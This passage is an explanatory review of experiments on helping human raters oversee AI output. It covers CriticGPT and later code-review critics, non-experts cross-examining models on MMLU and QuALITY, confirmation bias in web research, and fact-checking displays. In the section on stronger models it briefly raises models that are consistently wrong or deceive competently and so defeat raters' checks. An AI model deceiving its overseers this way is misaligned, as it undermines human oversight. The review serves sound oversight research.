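where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a number the researchers choose. Suppose one critique has a score of 1.0 and two comments, and another has a score of 0.6 and four comments. With λ at 0.1 the short critique wins, by 1.2 to 1.0. With λ at 0.3 the long one wins, by 1.8 to 1.6. The researchers tried four settings, which gave critiques with an average of about two, three, four or five comments. As the critiques got longer, they became more thorough and contained more false or trivial complaints.

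In one condition, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT and could keep, delete, edit or add comments. These human-AI teams were more thorough than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT, though more than unaided contractors did. At a given level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

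The contractors therefore helped mainly by deleting bad comments, which they did often, and less often added new ones. But they had years of Python experience, and the experiment included no raters without it, who might have deleted good comments or kept bad ones. The measurement is also somewhat circular, because the contractors who judged whether a reported problem was real came from the same pool as those who edited the comments. A false claim about an obscure library that fooled one of them might well have fooled another.

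McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, later chose a balance for an OpenAI code reviewer that engineers use every day. They describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment, and accept that their own reviewer will miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. In simplified notation, they want each comment to have a high value of

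$$pB - V - (1-p)F$$

where p is the chance that the comment is correct, B is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage a false alarm does.

Experts and non-experts need different amounts of time to check a comment. In a made-up example, a correct comment saves an hour and a false one wastes fifteen minutes, not counting the time spent checking. If an expert can check a comment in five minutes, it is worth showing to them when it has at least a 27% chance of being correct. For a non-expert who needs half an hour, the chance has to be at least 60%. A critic tuned for experts would then show non-experts many comments that aren't worth their time, and a critic tuned for non-experts would leave out comments that experts could use.

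Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run programs than when it saw only the lines that had changed. They also argue that an automated check used during training should be more sensitive than a reviewer whose comments people have to read, because a false alarm does less harm when no engineer has to investigate it.

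### What the contractors missed, and why

Experienced contractors missed many bugs even after spending fifty minutes on a short program. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and gave three reasons, from most to least important: contractors wrote fewer comments when they had no help; they sometimes lacked the necessary domain knowledge, for example of a particular Python library; and some of the planted bugs were hard to find. This ranking is the researchers' impression, not a measurement. It suggests that an AI critic can supply some specialist knowledge, but that much of CriticGPT's advantage came from thoroughness, which a longer checklist or better pay might partly provide.

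In the same project, the researchers had CriticGPT criticise a large share of the answers in finished ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise, a second contractor reread "flawless" answers without a critique and gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

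The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a rereading without that selection, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made contractors four times as good at finding flaws. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of the flagged answers would be 6% of the total. Contractors may also have lowered some ratings because a critique was persuasive, and there was no answer key to check them against. The result still shows that a critic can help pick out labels that deserve a second look.

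### Finding flaws and choosing the better answer

All of these experiments count flaws or compare critiques, but a preference label records which of two answers a rater chose. Early critics did little to improve that choice.

Before turning to lists of criticisms, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to the combined judgement of five unassisted people, which they treated as the correct answer. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance. Raters did decide faster with assistance. The researchers abandoned this design because detecting any effect took much more work.

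An appendix to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes a cleaner test that used solutions to competitive programming problems, where automatic tests show which programs work. Each contractor saw one program that passed and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to say which was which without running either. Some also saw a model's critique of each program. Contractors' accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder, and the critiques made no significant difference.

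The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage. They had sampled many attempts from the model to get correct solutions to hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug in each program. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. The experiment found no clear benefit, but this is weak evidence about what a better critic could do. Still, of all the experiments in the two projects, this one is the closest to raters' work of labeling answers, and it used tests instead of other raters' opinions to determine which answers were correct.

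### Where reviewers look

A critique can change how people search as well as what they know. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues studied this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers, who all had professional experience and had programmed for an average of 11 years. The developers completed 72 reviews of short Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Some were bugs, but most were weaknesses such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

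The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers worked unaided. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told the developers that it was machine-generated.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
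|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and reported more issues in total than developers working alone, but they found no more of the planted ones. Most of the additional issues were minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues an average of 1.6. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the tool may not have slowed developers down, but it didn't save them time either.

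GPT-4's reviews named an average of 42% of the planted issues. If developers had searched as carefully as before and then added whatever GPT-4 had found, they should have done better than 50%. If developers and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, the combined figure would have been about 71%. Instead, the assisted developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to and added few planted issues of their own, missing some they would otherwise have found.

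Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's review only after they have written their own, which would keep their search independent. They warn that the study may have missed real effects because its sample was small. The 89% may mean either that GPT-4's comments were mostly correct or that developers accepted them too easily. It's impossible to tell which from this experiment because nobody planted false comments.

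The researchers chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, so that raters would not need domain knowledge. The result is therefore about attention, since people who were fully able to judge the code still looked less widely once they had a list to work from. A rater who doesn't know the subject has fewer ideas about where else to look and might rely on the list even more, but this experiment did not include such raters.

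### How strong critics are in 2026

The critics in these experiments are now outdated. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of patches (proposed changes to existing code) that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. Unlike the critics of 2024, these reviewers could read the whole code base, run it and write their own tests.

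The errors in these patches were natural, not planted. All 90 patches had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The errors are therefore hard to spot, and the answer key doesn't depend on a rater having noticed them first. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
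|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 1 cent |

Depending on the setting, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. With more effort, Opus caught twelve more wrong patches and raised no additional false alarms. But even the best setting was far from reliable. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, merging everything Opus accepted at high effort would raise a project's share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

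The reviewers are probably more accurate than these figures, because the stronger tests may be too strict. They are based on the official fix and sometimes check for behaviour that the problem report never mentioned. Shen and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong patches, and in only six cases did it classify the tested behaviour as clearly required by the report. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted just one of those six. In 32 of the other cases, the classifier labelled the behaviour as not required, so accepting the patch may have been reasonable.

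The written comments were more informative than the verdicts. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 named the defect that made it wrong and another 64 named it in part, but the model did not treat it as a reason to reject the patch. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to real defects that the official fix also had. Only one reported a defect that did not occur, though two more could not be verified.

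This changes what a human reviewer would have to contribute. CriticGPT's contractors spent much of their effort deleting false or trivial comments. A person reading these newer reviews would more often have to decide whether a true comment matters. That depends on what Django's users and maintainers need, which a newcomer can't find out by running the code. This interpretation relies on classifications that language models made without human checks, and the experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how well people would decide. Two of the three researchers also work for a company whose tool uses reviews of this kind, although the results do little to promote it.

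Catching some errors still takes knowledge that critics don't have. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found every textbook bug in every run, including a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. When spotting the bug required knowing a convention of the field that the code did not mention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method. All five reviews of it criticized an assumption about sorting but rated the implementation correct. Five functions are too few for a general estimate, but those reviews would have given a non-expert no hint of the real error, which a specialist who knew the convention could have caught.

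In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants with basic Python knowledge used a coding agent to write six functions. Some of the code was sound, some had a blatant defect, and some had a silent one. Participants could edit the code, run it on inputs of their choice, question the agent, and use ready-made checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of this type in which 36 participants felt confident but missed silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault, much like the Python students who tested programs only on simple inputs.

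## Experiments in which non-experts question a model before answering

A rater given a written critique can only accept it, reject it or look elsewhere. In a conversation, the rater can also ask what a term means, question a weak step, or start again to see whether the model gives the same answer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment to test how much this helps non-experts.

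### Exam questions and unread stories

Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. The QuALITY questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. The MMLU results are the better guide to raters without domain expertise, because participants lacked time rather than knowledge on QuALITY.

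The broker Surge AI recruited five people for each question set. One person in each group did far better than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded these two because the design requires people who do worse than the model on their own. The other eight each answered 100 questions with the model, then a different 100 without it. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, small and weak by current standards. Participants decided what to ask it and could reset the conversation, which removed its earlier replies from its input.

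| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert level, from earlier publications | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person using the model scored about ten points or more above both an unaided person and the best version of the model alone. On MMLU, assistance closed 18 points of the 33-point gap between one unaided person and the expert level. But no experts took part in the experiment. The 90% for MMLU is its creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the 93.5% comes from teams of people who read the stories without a time limit. A single specialist might well score less than 90% on questions from so many subjects.

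The model also raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy of 75%. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### What the participants asked

One MMLU question describes a farmer who sells land on condition that buyers build only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and asks what kind of legal provision this is. A participant first asked the model the question without the answer options, and it answered "restrictive covenant", which wasn't one of them. After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of several options and then which of them would cover a limit on plot size. The model chose "negative covenant". The participant reset again, asked the whole question with all four options, got the same answer, and correctly chose it.

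Participants wrote pages of notes on what worked. They learned to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the model in between because it tended to stick to its mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

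Bowman and colleagues thought this kind of cross-examination helped people get more out of the model than direct questions did. They based this on the transcripts and notes. No comparison group used the model without cross-examining it, so they could not measure how much of the gain came from cross-examination.

Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which ordinary raters don't, so they could learn when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found that across studies, AI explanations were correlated with gains over the better of the person or the AI alone when people got such feedback, and with losses when they didn't. In Bowman's experiment, accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so any learning must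 have happened early or been small.

### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues later obtained the transcripts, along with those of a repeat that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. In *Confirmation bias*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, they counted how many messages participants sent before each answer. On MMLU, correct answers followed an average of 4.5 messages and wrong answers 5.6. In the repeat, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who sent more than one message or reset the conversation were less likely to be right. Accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the model at all.

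Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simple rule may explain some of the gain: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions. The model is right on a share m₁ of those, and on a share m₀ of the rest. The two scores are then

$$\text{person using the rule} = k + (1-k)\,m_0 \qquad \text{model alone} = k\,m_1 + (1-k)\,m_0$$

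and the difference between them is

$$\text{gain over the model} = k\,(1-m_1)$$

Non-experts who question a model before answering benefit only on questions they could have answered without help. On all other questions, they copy every mistake the model makes.

The rule is enough to produce a result like Bowman's. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the MMLU participants did. If the model is also right 57% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, someone following the rule will get the 43% they know plus 57% of the remaining 57%, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because people have partial knowledge and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Still, a person can reach that score without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning.

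The message counts are weaker evidence that participants followed the rule. People ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so wrong answers would come with more messages even if every extra message helped a little. The counts also vary too little around their average for most correct answers to have come after one message or none, so participants clearly questioned the model a good deal, though the counts don't show how much the questioning helped.

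The rule also can't explain the results on QuALITY, where nobody knew the story in advance. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy, yet people using the model still did much better than people or the model alone. The most likely reason is that participants could check a quotation without special knowledge, which is rarely possible with a point of property law.

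A person and a model can each benefit from deferring to the other when unsure. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had 30 medical students discuss paediatrics questions with GPT-4 Turbo, after which both sides answered again. The accuracy of the initially better partner, which was the model in 26 pairs, rose from 76.8% to 82.7%. Before the discussion, on the fifth of questions where that partner was least confident, it was right only 24.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the other partner. However, the students were training to answer such questions, and they chose which ones to discuss. In one exchange, a student who was right gave way to a model that was wrong but completely consistent, and became more confident.

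### Better models leave less to correct

The gain from the rule shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A person who knows 43% of the answers adds 18 points to the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time, but only about four points if the model is right 90% of the time and less than one point at 98%. People are also sometimes wrong when they feel sure. If they are right on 95% of the answers they feel sure of, the rule lowers accuracy once the model gets more than 95% of those questions right.

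*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a larger experiment, found something similar. It recruited 650 people online and had each chat with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b to help answer MMLU questions. The table gives results for the participants who could use the model straight away. The figures for people alone are ranges because the two groups differed slightly.

| Subject | People alone | People with Llama | Llama alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
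|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78–81% | 86% | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| High-school maths | 41–45% | 62% | 64% | 70% | 85% |
| College maths | 28–40% | 46% | 41% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics | 46–55% | 67% | 62% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79% | 72% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

People using Llama roughly matched or outscored the model on its own. People using GPT-4o scored much higher than people working alone, but in maths and physics they scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o on its own.

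Participants went wrong mostly because the model had not given them the right answer, rather than because they refused to accept it. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a participant ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly when it got the full text. The model had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of them. In the others it had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the participant had rephrased the question and left out something important. The interface blocked copying and pasting, so people had to put the question in their own words. A company could avoid this problem by giving the model the complete item, but people may then simply adopt the model's answer. When Sheffer's students saw the model's answer without discussing it, their accuracy rose from 77% to 91%, close to the model's own 90%.

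Bowman's result is also unusual among experiments on people and AI in general. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone. People with AI did better by about half a standard deviation on average. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between studies.

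### Questions outside the raters' knowledge

If prior knowledge explains much of the gain on MMLU, most of the gain should disappear when people know almost nothing about the subject. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Before using the model, they were right 55% of the time, as they would be if they knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest.

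The model was GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked it directly, it answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly, so a participant who always deferred to those answers would have scored 75%. A tutorial taught participants the techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended, including resetting the conversation and asking true-or-false questions. Participants in the new experiment could not look anything up elsewhere, and they typically spent about seven minutes on a question. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

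After questioning the model, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly below that baseline. Accuracy was 73% among those who had read both arguments and 69% among those who had not. The planned tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments.

Participants, who scored 71% overall, answered about 82% of questions correctly when the model's direct answer was right, but only 37.5% (72 of 192) when it was wrong. So they corrected 72 of the model's errors but replaced roughly 100 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

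Questioning exposed a mistake in fewer than 72 of these conversations. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 and found that in 20 of them, the model had given the correct answer this time. In 12 others, the participant had got nothing useful from the model, had apparently clicked the wrong option by accident, or had another source for the answer. In the remaining 40, which amount to about one in five of the model's errors, the participant had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

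Reading arguments for both answers seemed to make participants more accurate where the model was wrong, and the researchers saw no matching loss where it was right. Because the model was wrong on only one question in four, this barely changed overall accuracy. The result is promising for reducing errors that raters copy from a model, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. By contrast, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong.

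Recchia and colleagues also tried using participants' questioning strategies without the participants. They gave GPT-3.5 a transcript from each person and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. The most successful imitation reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 75% when the model was asked directly. Because this was the best of 192 attempts, its score is partly due to chance. The researchers also think the long exchanges mainly gave the model more steps in which to revise its reasoning, and newer models already do this before they answer.

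### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Because seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources is a hard test, the team gave people much better conditions in its main experiment. It recruited 106 British freelancers who had done well on a small version of the task and paid them $17.50 a question. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they read a reasoned answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48. Then they searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability.

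Half of the non-experts also got guidance, which was six questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. For example, one item asks for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ only in whether they use *klaku* or *krixa*, and the first suggestion is to look up both words. The guidance was often less useful than this. Specialists reviewed it for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

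| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, web research and guidance | 73% |
| Web research only (ten people) | 73% |
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |

Guidance made no significant difference, and the scores were consistent enough to rule out a gain of more than a point or two on these questions. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance scored slightly lower (72%) than those without (74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus per correct answer and relaxed the rules on how to use the 20 minutes.

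The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer did as well as those who did. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison can't show that seeing the answer did harm. But there is no sign that GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, added anything to what a patient person could find alone.

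Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after doing their own research. The research, which was meant to test the answer, on average made them more confident in it. Confidence rose even on questions where GPT-4 was wrong, though by less. This happened with and without guidance, and also in the wave that paid participants for accuracy. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support for its answer. One participant, who had struggled with a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

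Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Some increase in confidence can be reasonable when a search finds no objection, because if the search had a fair chance of exposing an error, finding none is mild evidence that the answer is right. But someone who judges evidence accurately will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, because the searches that find a problem should outweigh those that don't. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they either gave too little weight to contrary evidence or treated a search as a better test than it was.

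The experiment cannot exclude another explanation. GPT-4 learned from the web, and it may have got those twelve questions wrong because much of the web material on them is misleading. People who had never seen its answers might then have moved towards the same wrong answers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to track the confidence of people who research the same questions without first seeing an answer.

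*What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on medical self-diagnosis, provides some independent support for confirmation bias. Participants became more confident when an AI agreed with their view but barely less confident when it contradicted them. However, they often changed their answer after a contradiction, so many were also deferring to the AI. A rater who starts out believing the model could easily do both, by accepting its answer and then treating whatever they find as evidence for it.

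### Would stronger models change the result?

Both of Recchia's experiments used models from 2023, and no one appears to have published a study repeating either of them, or Bowman's design, with a 2026 model. A current model would make fewer errors and write better guidance. The specialists rejected much of GPT-4's guidance, so better guidance might well have helped.

The errors that remain may be harder to find by questioning. Participants who noticed that GPT-3.5 was wrong mostly did so because it contradicted itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives competently. None of the models in these experiments had instructions to mislead anyone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which human advisers argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes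 wrong. Many of the judges who questioned them made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

The two-option format probably made the model's errors easier to correct. But the questions were chosen to be obscure to the people answering them, and 20 minutes is a short time to learn about a topic such as surgery. Recchia and colleagues expect that confirmation bias may be weaker where checking is easier, for example when the judges are experts.

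## Fact-checking experiments with search results, explanations and verdicts

Raters can already search the web, so an AI assistant is useful only if it adds to what they can find themselves. How much they can find depends on the subject. Recchia's freelancers reached 73% accuracy on two-option questions by searching the web, but non-experts with web access do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions with four options.

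### What search alone can do

Those science questions come from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists tried to write questions that people could not answer with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which tracks models' scores, reports scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. According to Steel.dev, another benchmark tracker, the non-experts had more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access per question. Excluding mistakes that the experts identified afterwards raises their score to 74%.

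Guessing would score 25%, so half an hour of searching and the non-experts' existing knowledge together added about nine points. One question, which appears in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, and test-takers must choose which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart. A physicist recognises that the uncertainty principle applies and needs two lines of arithmetic. A non-expert can find an article on the principle in seconds, but must first work out that it applies.

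Models now score far higher than either group. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Artificial Analysis's table, 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores have saturated. These scores are only loosely comparable with the human ones, which appear to cover all 448 questions. Diamond contains only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, so non-experts would score low on it by design. Even so, a non-expert who copied a current model's answers would easily outscore the specialists. GPQA doesn't measure whether that person could find the few answers the model gets wrong.

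### Passages or explanations

An assistant can show people the source text or explain what it means. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of help in an experiment with 80 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true or false, drawn from a pool of 200 that other people had written to be hard to check.

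The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, picked by a retrieval program. The third saw the claims with a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which drew on the same paragraphs and included a verdict. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

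ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows each group's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was right and claims where it was wrong, even for groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
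| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The passages raised overall accuracy from 59% to 73%, and ChatGPT's explanations raised it to 74%. People took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation were right less than half the time. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them suspicious. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Someone who always trusted it would have scored 78%, compared with the group's 74%.

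People who overruled a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, as Recchia's participants did with the same model. One claim, written in flowery language, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled this false but then reported that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, a contradiction anyone could notice.

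Showing explanations for and against each claim removed the over-reliance, but it also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and fell from 87% to 73% on those it got right. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, overall accuracy was about 69%, no better than with the passages. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. In the explanation against it, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth, but in the explanation in favour it repeated that he ranks third and cited Wikipedia. A reader who didn't follow baseball could not tell which ranking ChatGPT had made up. In about 27% of their written reasons, people said that both explanations had ended up supporting the same answer. That is a useful clue, but people would not have it if a model argued more skilfully for the wrong side.

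Giving people the passages along with the explanation didn't solve the problem either. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read more than the explanation, but they scored only 43% when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. When ChatGPT was right, they scored 87%, compared with 79% for the passages-only group, but this gain was not statistically significant. Groups of 16 are too small to show whether differences of this size are real.

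For about 18% of claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some necessary evidence, and both ChatGPT and the people who read the paragraphs were less accurate on those claims. People who check an AI only against the sources it used will tend to miss whatever those sources leave out.

### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the errors a chatbot makes in ordinary use, rather than deliberately tricky claims like Si's. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked whether each sentence was accurate. For example, a sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

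The fact-checking assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training, checked every sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable checks that agreed with that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual ratings from the 475 people who worked without help were right 75.1% of the time. These people came from an online pool selected for general competence, not for skill at checking facts.

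On those figures, a developer might as well leave people out. But the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On 280 sentences, 62% or fewer of its checks agreed with each other, and there its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. The majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3% of the same sentences. This makes routing worthwhile, which means sending each item either to the AI or to people, here according to the AI's confidence. If the AI's overall accuracy is a, and the share s of items goes to people, then

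$$\text{accuracy with routing} = a + s\,(h_s - a_s)$$

where h_s and a_s are the accuracy of the people and the AI on that share. With 280 of 1,918 sentences going to people, s is 14.6%. The difference of 10.8 points on those sentences therefore adds about 1.6 points overall, which takes accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be somewhat smaller. The gain also depends on raters being more accurate than the AI on the sentences they receive. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, and sending those to raters would have lowered accuracy.

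### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

Routing gives the assistant an awkward job, because it now has to help people on exactly the sentences where it is less reliable than they are. To find out which parts of its output were useful there, Jain and colleagues ran ten groups with an average of 72 people each and no overlap between them:

- One group worked without the assistant.
- One saw the assistant's search queries and the results they returned.
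- One saw the search results and selected evidence, a short numbered list of word-for-word quotations with links.
- Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning (with the evidence it cited), its verdicts and its confidence score.
- One saw a debate, in the form of two complete fact-checks, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Everyone could also search the web. The researchers told assisted raters that the system was still learning and could make mistakes, and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect.

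Only search results with selected evidence made a significant difference, raising individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. (A figure caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown by whether the AI was right.) In numbers of sentences, the average rater in three of the groups would have done as follows:

| Display | Correct, of 169 sentences the AI got right | Correct, of 111 sentences the AI got wrong |
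|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 68 |
| Search results and evidence | 134 | 71 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 146 | about 50 |

The evidence alone improved raters' accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly and didn't reduce it on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they got 12 more of the sentences the AI had judged correctly right, but about 21 fewer of those it had judged wrongly. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly better than that of raters with no help. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only a verdict, the drop in their accuracy on sentences the AI had judged wrongly was just short of statistical significance.

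An assistant could be useful even on sentences it misjudges because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the final verdict can be wrong even when the search results and quotations are good. An assistant might find the right page, quote the right line and then misread it. A rater can still read that line correctly, but may adopt the assistant's misreading if it is also shown. Raw search results didn't help, although raters spent more time on them than on any other display. Raters seem to have benefited from having the few relevant lines picked out for them.

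The debate group scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten, though not significantly below the unaided group. Its members did no better than unaided raters where the AI's usual verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong, so they may have ignored the display. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Si's participants had only two short paragraphs to compare and clearly used them. In both experiments, showing both sides prevented over-reliance but did not make people more accurate than they were with the sources.

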